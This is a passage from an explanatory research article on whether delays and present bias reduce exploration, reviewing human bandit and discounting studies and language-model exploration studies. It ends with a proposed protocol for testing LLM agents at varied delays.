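Exploring also didn't always lower the expected immediate reward. In the second experiment, one-third of the new wheels were entirely black and the rest had between 5% and 100% gold, so a new wheel had 35% gold on average. The starting wheels had between 20% and 60%, in steps of 5. For four of the nine possible starting wheels, a new wheel was therefore at least as good on average on the current spin. Present bias gives no reason to refuse a new wheel in those cases, so including them could only weaken the effect being tested.

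The delayed group explored more than the immediate group when the current wheel was good, which is when exploring requires a sacrifice and present bias should matter. But it explored less when the current wheel was poor, which present bias doesn't predict. Both differences fit a simpler explanation, that some people in the delayed group were choosing almost at random.

The individual results support this. For 14 of the 44 people in the delayed group, the quality of the current wheel had no reliable effect on their choices, compared with 2 of the 46 in the immediate group. When Rich and Gureckis repeated the analysis with only the 30 most responsive people from each group, the interval still included zero (−0.08 to 0.72), so confusion doesn't seem to have hidden a clear effect. In other studies, however, choices that become more random at longer delays could easily create a false effect.

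Rich and Gureckis ran a third experiment to find out whether the videos and sliders produced present bias at all. They recruited 30 students and excluded one. The experiment involved no exploration. Students chose repeatedly between two buttons that each gave 90 seconds of video and slider task combined. One button started with the video and the other with the slider task. In some sets of choices, one button also gave 10 seconds more video.

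On average the students had no preference for getting the video first. The original prediction depended on such a preference, so the earlier null results are much weaker evidence against it. But this experiment may not have tested present bias well either. The students rated the videos much higher than the sliders, yet showed almost no preference for the button that gave more video. Rich and Gureckis think many may not have noticed the difference. Some may also have preferred to save the video for last.

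Earlier studies had suggested that such rewards would work. In a study by Solnick and colleagues, people chose an immediate 90-second break from an annoying noise over a 120-second break after a minute's wait, but chose the longer break when both options began 30 seconds later. However, Rich and Gureckis point out that this study and a similar one with video games had only 10 to 15 people in each condition. They recommend that researchers confirm that their chosen rewards produce present bias before using them to study something else.

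A delay test should include a positive control for discounting, run on the same participants with the same rewards and delays. If a participant choosing between a short video now and a longer one in five minutes doesn't care when the video comes, the experimenter shouldn't expect a five-minute delay to affect that participant's exploration through discounting. The control is best run first, because if it fails, the experimenter can avoid the cost of the main study.

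To measure impatience, experimenters need rewards that people receive at different times, such as videos or payments on different dates. Money paid at the end of the session suits a control condition.

Rich and Gureckis also consider that present bias may not affect exploration. If people enjoy finding out what a new wheel looks like, part of the reward for exploring comes immediately. In their task, both groups saw the new wheel right away, so curiosity could have encouraged exploration equally in both.

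### Impatience about money

A simpler approach is to use a questionnaire to measure people's impatience and see whether impatient people explore less. In *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020) gave 82 students 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, such as $11 today or $30 in a week. One in four students received their choice from one of the questions. The students also played the Horizon Task, in which they could use information for either one or six choices.

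At first sight, the result seems to fit the theory. Students who discounted money more steeply showed less directed exploration (r = −0.30), meaning that their choices of the less-known machine increased less when more choices remained. Discounting was almost uncorrelated with random exploration (r = 0.04).

An impatient person should choose the less-known machine less often when six choices remain, because the information is useful only for later choices. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues found no such relation (r = −0.01). Instead, more impatient students chose the less-known machine more often when only one choice remained and the information was useless (r = 0.35). Because they started from a higher rate, their rate increased less when six choices remained, so they appeared to explore less.

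Sadeghiyeh and colleagues suggest that impatient people also take more risks. Liking risk would make them choose the less-known machine more often in both conditions, but impatience would counteract this when six choices remained. The researchers didn't measure risk-taking, so this is a guess. The impatient students were also less accurate overall, but random choice can't be the whole explanation. Choosing at random would bring people closer to picking the less-known machine half the time, whereas the correlation implies that a student one standard deviation above the average in impatience picked it about 57% of the time.

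The measure of directed exploration was weak in this group. On average, the students chose the less-known machine 51% of the time with one choice left and 55% of the time with six left, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). Only 47 of the 82 students chose it more often with six left.

Impatience about money has no obvious bearing on such a short task. The questionnaire used delays of 7 to 186 days. Under the hyperbolic formula, even at the steepest discount rate in the group, a reward ten minutes away keeps 99.8% of its immediate value. If people discounted by clock time at those rates, all the students should have explored as though they didn't discount at all. A link between the two measures therefore needs another explanation, such as a general habit of neglecting whatever comes later.

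Meyers and Koehler, in *Individual differences in exploring versus exploiting and links to delay discounting*, tested the link in several tasks and got inconsistent results. In the secretary problem, participants interviewed up to 40 candidates one at a time and had to hire or reject each on the spot, knowing only how that person compared with earlier candidates. In a betting game, they could either predict which of two lights would come on, without learning whether they were right, or watch the lights and earn nothing. In a third task, they could draw as many samples as they liked from two boxes before choosing one box for a final draw.

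The table shows how strongly exploration in each task correlated with preferring later, larger sums of money. A positive number means that patient people explored more.

| Study | Rejecting candidates | Watching the lights | Sampling the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 0.04 | −0.11 | – |
| Study 3 | 0.44 | 0.09 | – |
| Study 4 | 0.08 | – | 0.21 |

The correlation in the hiring task was 0.44 in the earlier study but only 0.08 when Meyers and Koehler repeated the test in a preregistered study. With 178 people in the earlier study and 169 in the later one, chance alone is unlikely to produce so large a gap. The later study had four rounds of hiring instead of two and offered a bonus to the best performers, but the results don't show whether either change caused the drop.

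People who explored a lot in one task didn't reliably explore a lot in another; correlations between tasks ranged from −0.33 to 0.29 across the studies. But in the two studies whose hiring task had two 40-candidate rounds, the number of rejections in the first round correlated at 0.71 or more with the number in the second. Meyers and Koehler conclude that people adapt to the demands of each task, and that this outweighs any general tendency to explore.

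A questionnaire about money therefore cannot replace varying the delay within the exploration task. A correlation with such a questionnaire also cannot validate a delay task, because the correlation can arise for the wrong reason and a sound task might show none. It is safer to test each person at several delays and compare her results across them. The results of Sadeghiyeh and colleagues also show why a study should report the useful-information and useless-information conditions separately, as well as the difference between them.

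### How far ahead people look

A delay can reduce exploration only in people who consider how they could use information later. The evidence that people do this is mixed, even in tasks without a delay.

In experiments that Rich and Gureckis published in 2018, people explored more when they expected to encounter an option more often later.

Before testing delay, the experimenter can also check whether people respond to the number of later uses by offering the try without a delay, first with one later use and then with ten. In the running example, one later use never justifies giving up 0.2, while ten justify it for anyone with a γ above about 0.57. A person who explores equally often in both cases either ignores the number of uses or explores for another reason, so her response to a delay would be hard to interpret.

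How people respond to the number of uses is a poor measure of their patience, though. With no delay, an agent that doesn't discount explores only if there will be at least two later uses, and so does an agent with γ = 0.9. An agent with γ = 0.7 needs three. Someone could respond correctly to the number of uses and still have almost any discount factor above one-half.

Knox, Otto and colleagues (2012), in *The Nature of Belief-Directed Exploratory Choice in Human Decision-Making*, reached a less favourable conclusion about planning. Participants chose among options whose payoffs changed over time, so an option that had been worse might since have become better. Knox and colleagues compared people's choices and response times with models of how they might update their beliefs and plan. People kept track of possible changes even in options they weren't choosing, but they picked whichever option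 they believed would pay the most right away and didn't seem to consider how what they learned from a choice could help them later.

Such a person can look like an explorer. Suppose she knows that one option paid 10 and another paid 8 some time ago, and that the second may have improved since. The longer she stays away from it, the more likely she thinks it is to have improved. Eventually she expects it to pay more than 10 and switches. She learns something by switching, but she gives up no expected reward to do so, so this isn't exploration in the sense used here. Random choice can also make a short-sighted person look like an explorer. In simulations, a short-sighted chooser that sometimes picked at random found the better option nearly as often as an ideal planner did.

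These results may be compatible with Rich and Gureckis's. In Knox and colleagues' task, people had to work out how the options might be changing, which may have left them little attention for planning. Rich and Gureckis's participants had a more direct reason to think about later encounters. People may look ahead only when a task makes the later uses of information obvious.

If so, a delay task that hides the later choices could make patient people seem to ignore future learning, which is another reason for the on-screen counter of later choices. Keeping the option's quality fixed also stops a person's estimate of its immediate payoff from rising while she waits. Asking her before each try what she expects the option to pay on that try alone would show whether she thinks she is giving anything up.

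## Running the test on language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads a written record of the task so far and replies with its next action. An experimenter can run the delay task thousands of times on the same agent, starting each run with a blank record. But the task consists entirely of text, so its wording can change the result, and it is not obvious what counts as one step of delay.

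A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no study that varied how long a language model must wait before it can use what it learns by exploring. Existing studies either measure exploration without varying that delay or measure patience in tasks with nothing to explore.

### How language models explore

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues reported in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024) that language models don't explore reliably. To find out why, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues gave three sizes of Google's Gemma2 model bandit problems lasting 50 steps in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025). Even when the models wrote out their reasoning first, the smallest tried four of ten options on average and the two larger ones tried six or seven. Without written reasoning, all three tried about a quarter of the options.

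Schmied and colleagues then asked the largest model to calculate and follow UCB, a standard rule that gives a bonus to options the agent knows little about. Its calculations identified the right option 87% of the time. Even when the calculation was correct, the model chose the best option it had already tried (58%) more often than the option with the highest UCB score (21%). This failure reduces exploration even if the model does not discount later rewards.

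When the agent began by trying every option once, the largest model did almost as well as UCB. It could use information that it would not have sought, which is the pattern the free-information test is designed to detect. Other studies are less encouraging. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) divides a model's shortfall into what it failed to find and what it found but failed to use. In one setting, Mistral Large fell short by 0.33, of which 0.26 came from failing to use what it had found. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) also tested finding and using information separately, and every model used past results less well than a simple linear regression did. Experimenters therefore can't assume that a model will use the information it has.

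*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that models explore too little for reasons other than impatience. In one of its tasks, a model searches a tree with a fixed number of queries. Some branches have high values early and then level off, while others start low and end much higher. The score is the best value found by the end, so discounting gives a model no reason to prefer branches with high early values. With 48 queries, GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting scored 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.96 for a simple search program. Splitting the 48 queries among four separate runs and keeping the best result raised GPT-5's score to 0.94. GPT-5 could find the good branches, but in a single run it tended to stay on the first branch it chose.

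Reasoning before answering seems to help most in simple tasks. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models and people the same two bandit problems. With two options and ten choices, reasoning raised directed exploration to about the human level in some models and above it in others. With four options whose payoffs drifted over 300 choices, models stayed well below people even with reasoning, although each model played this version only 15 times.

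Some studies come closer to testing whether models value later opportunities. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most models gave almost no weight to whether a new element would open up further combinations, but OpenAI's o1 gave this more weight than people did. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) evaluated Centaur, a language model trained on human choices, on the Horizon Task, which doesn't vary the wait.

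### How patient language models seem

Researchers usually measure a model's time preference by offering it a choice between a smaller sum sooner and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) favours this method because it separates preference from attention and planning. For the same reason, the method can't show whether a model plans far enough ahead to see how information would be useful. The answers also may not follow any discount curve. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices did not shift consistently in the expected direction as the wait and the extra money changed.

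A model may also recognise the questionnaire. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a model was asked how it had chosen. The model called the questions a classic way to measure a discount rate and said it had estimated where a typical hyperbolic discounter would switch. This explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, but it shows that a model could produce a human-like discount curve from its training text.

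Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, measured patience through a model's choices. At each simulated minute, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could eat a marshmallow for 1 point or keep waiting for 2 points at the end. It waited to the end in 76% of 19,200 runs. Most prompts assigned the model an age or a craving for sweets, and these had very large effects. A model playing a child had about 66 times the odds of eating in any given minute as one playing an adult. With no age or craving in the prompt, almost every run lasted to the end. The task therefore mostly measured the patience of the assigned character. It also delayed a reward rather than the point at which information becomes useful.

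*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found that preferences inferred from standard questionnaires did not consistently predict what models did in three games. The preferences concerned fairness, other players and the environment rather than patience, so the result is only indirect evidence that the patience a model states may not match the patience it shows in its choices.

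Their model of decision-making is still directly useful because it separates a discount factor from the probability that an agent looks only one step ahead on a given choice. A delay task can distinguish the two. An agent that doesn't discount but looks only one step ahead on 30% of its choices tries the uncertain option 70% of the time at every delay. A discounting agent that always looks further ahead explores at short delays and stops at longer ones.

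*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested the effect of giving agents missing information about their goal at different points in their work. Agents solved 78% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when the information came a tenth of the way through, 50% when it came at three-tenths, and 39% at nine-tenths, which was about the same as with no information. However, the agents gave up nothing to get the information, and when it came later, they had less work left to use it on.

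*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on choosing the better direction partway through a long task. They averaged 62% when the deciding evidence was already visible and 21% when it would appear only after substantial further work, compared with 25% for random guessing. The two kinds of choice may also have differed in other ways, but a model that predicts distant consequences this badly could look impatient even if it gave them full weight.

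### What counts as a step

A delay of ten steps could mean ten turns (one message to the model and one reply), a certain number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), ten tool calls, or ten days that the prompt says have passed.

Tool calls are a poor unit because the model decides how many to make. *UltraHorizon* (2025) avoids this by counting only interactions with the task's environment, leaving out note-taking, checks of the current state and calculations in Python. The number of turns in a simulated day can also vary for the same model, depending on the program that runs it. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took far fewer turns per simulated day in the commercial programs Claude Code and Codex than in the benchmark's own simple agent program.

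The best basic unit of delay is a turn on which the environment moves forward, as long as the study also reports tokens and tool calls. To see which unit affects the model's choices, the experimenter can keep the delay at ten turns but make each message ten times longer, or describe the ten turns as ten days.

The experimenter also has to decide whether the model only reads about the delay or goes through it. If the model makes its exploratory choice on turn 1, before any waiting, that choice can depend only on how the prompt describes the wait. The experimenter can give the model experience of waiting by putting finished rounds in the record before the choice. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the slow learning that made the TD(0) agent look impatient can't occur during the test, though it could if the experimenter trains the model on the task.

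### What stays in the record

As long as the record fits in the model's context window (the text it can read at once), the model can reread the exact result of the try instead of having to remember it. But some agent programs delete or summarise old text, so the experimenter should check that the result is still there.

The model may not use the result even when it is in the record. JafariRaviz and colleagues suspected that long records led models to settle too early, so they periodically replaced the record with a summary. On a task with 48 queries, six summaries raised a small model's score from 0.33 to 0.62. But the summaries also listed unexplored areas and prompted the model to consider whether it was stuck, so the shorter record may not explain the gain.

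Repetition can also bias a model's choices. Schmied and colleagues gave models records in which one action appeared up to 100 times. The smallest Gemma2 model then chose the most frequent action up to 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest. If a delay task made a small model press the safe button 30 times while waiting, it might keep pressing it afterwards. Waiting turns should not mention either option, and each round should start a new conversation so that earlier refusals don't encourage later ones.

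### Prompts and errors that imitate impatience

The names of the options can matter more than their payoffs. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice of three options in *Semantic Bandits*, and scored each model from 0 (always chose the best option) to 1 (always chose the worst). When Qwen3-32B recommended clothes, it scored 0.16 with meaningless option names such as "f4tjo5", 0.01 when the best option was called "Highest" and the worst "Lowest", and 0.90 when those two names were swapped. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much less sensitive to the names, and each condition had only ten runs. Still, names such as "safe" and "risky" could easily hide an effect of delay.

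Austin and colleagues also found that models explored more after negative rewards than after positive ones, and that adding "Make sure to explore" to a warning about names raised exploration considerably. A delay task should therefore avoid negative payoffs and any advice to explore. Instead of charging a fee for exploring, the experimenter can raise the safe option's payoff on the first turn, so that exploring means giving up more reward.

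The usual instruction to maximise total points affects the test, because it tells the model to value early and late points equally. If exploration then falls with delay, the model has not followed the instruction, perhaps by mistake. The experimenter can compare a prompt that doesn't mention timing with one that says all points count equally. A third version can give explicit weights, such as a 10% reduction in a point's value for each turn of waiting. This version serves as a positive control, because a model that understands the task should explore at delays of up to 14 turns but not at longer ones.

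Arithmetic errors can make a model refuse to explore at every delay or only at longer ones. Suppose the safe option in the running example gives 50 points and the uncertain one gives 100 or 0. Over the first choice and ten later ones, trying the uncertain option yields 680 points on average and always choosing the safe one yields 550, whatever the delay. A model that leaves out the possibility of returning to the safe option after a bad result calculates only 330 points for trying the uncertain one, so it refuses at every delay. A model that wrongly subtracts 50 points per turn of waiting from the explorer's total alone explores only when the delay is 2 turns or less, as an impatient agent with γ = 0.75 would.

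Asking for the two totals in a separate conversation reveals these errors. A model can give the correct totals and still not make the choice they support, as the Gemma2 result showed. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model recognised that it needed to inspect its options but committed itself before finishing.

### An example protocol

The protocol uses the running example with payoffs in points. For a delay of 10, the prompt could read:

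> There are two machines, k7f2qd and 4xw9mb. Machine k7f2qd pays 50 points every time. Machine 4xw9mb pays either 100 points every time or nothing every time, and the chance that it pays 100 is 30%. Choose one machine now. You will immediately see what it pays. There will then be 10 waiting turns, 10 turns on which you choose a machine again, and 20 more waiting turns. Machine 4xw9mb will be available for the later choices only if you choose it now. On waiting turns you copy out a number and earn nothing, whichever machine you chose.

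The delays are 0, 1, 3, 10, 20 and 30 turns. Extra waiting turns at the end keep every round at 41 turns. Each waiting message contains a new five-digit number and about 50 tokens of text. The result of the first choice stays in the record and appears again at the top of every later choice.

The experimenter writes 20 versions of the prompt, with different machine names, sentence orders and cover stories, and runs each version three times in every cell of the design, for 60 conversations per cell. Using many versions matters because answers to the same version tend to be alike. If their correlation is 0.3, the 60 runs give about as much information as 38 independent ones, but 60 runs of only five versions would give about as much as 14. The model's sampling setting should allow its answers to vary between runs.

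| Condition | What changes | Delays | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main offer | Nothing | All six | 360 |
| Equal weights | The prompt says points count equally whenever they come | All six | 360 |
| Falling weights | Each turn of waiting reduces a point's value by 10% | All six | 360 |
| Second cost | Trying brings 10 extra points, or the safe machine pays 90 on turn 1 | All six | 360 |
| Practice | Two finished rounds come first, with delays of 0 and 30 | All six | 360 |
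| Free information | The prompt reveals that the uncertain machine pays 100 and keeps it open | 0, 10, 30 | 180 |
| Useless result | The later choices involve two other machines | 0, 10, 30 | 180 |
| Totals only | The model works out the expected total for each first choice | 0, 10, 30 | 180 |
| Longer messages | Waiting messages are ten times as long, and the prompt says so | 10, 30 | 120 |

The experimenter uses a pilot to find which second cost suits the model, as with the earlier subsidy and fee. In the practice condition, the experimenter forces the choice of the safe machine in one finished round and the uncertain machine in the other, in random order.

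The design needs 2,460 conversations. Most can stop after the first choice, because that choice shows whether the model explores. The free-information conversations should run through all ten later choices, as should a random fifth of the others, excluding those that ask only for totals. In half of these longer runs where the model has seen the uncertain machine's result, the experimenter asks the model what that machine paid. This recall check comes just before the first later choice. It should use versions without the repeated display, so that the model has to find the result in the record.

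| Explanation | Main offer | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Tries at every delay | Refuses when the result is useless |
| Curious or drawn to uncertainty | Tries at every delay | Also tries when the result is useless |
| Impatient | Tries only at short delays | Gives correct totals and uses free information after 30 turns |
| Charges the wait to exploring | Tries at delays of 0 and 1 only | The total it gives for trying falls by 50 per turn of delay |
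| Overlooks or misreads the result in a long record | May try, but chooses badly later | Fails the recall check or ignores free information after 30 turns |
| Calculates correctly but doesn't act on it | Refuses about equally often at every delay | Gives correct totals |
| Ignores future learning | Refuses at every delay | Gives 330 as the total for trying, but uses free information |
| Settled preference | Refuses at every delay | Refuses the machine even when the prompt reveals that it pays 100 |
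| Reacts to wording | Differs between prompts at the same delay | The difference follows the machine names or cover story |

If a model looks impatient in the main offer but explores at every delay in the equal-weights condition, it can plan across the wait and had been giving later points less weight by default. If it still explores less at longer delays, the experimenter should supply the correct totals in the prompt. If the model then explores, it had been miscalculating the totals. If longer delays still reduce exploration, the model may be ignoring the equal-weights instruction or reacting to the mention of a long wait. The falling-weights condition helps check whether it can follow stated weights.

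The experimenter should ask for reasoning before the choice in half the conversations and for an immediate answer in the other half, and report the two sets of results separately. After the last choice, the experimenter should also ask a few models what the task was meant to measure. If they name delay discounting, the experimenter can repeat the task with a new cover story to test whether recognising the task affected their choices.
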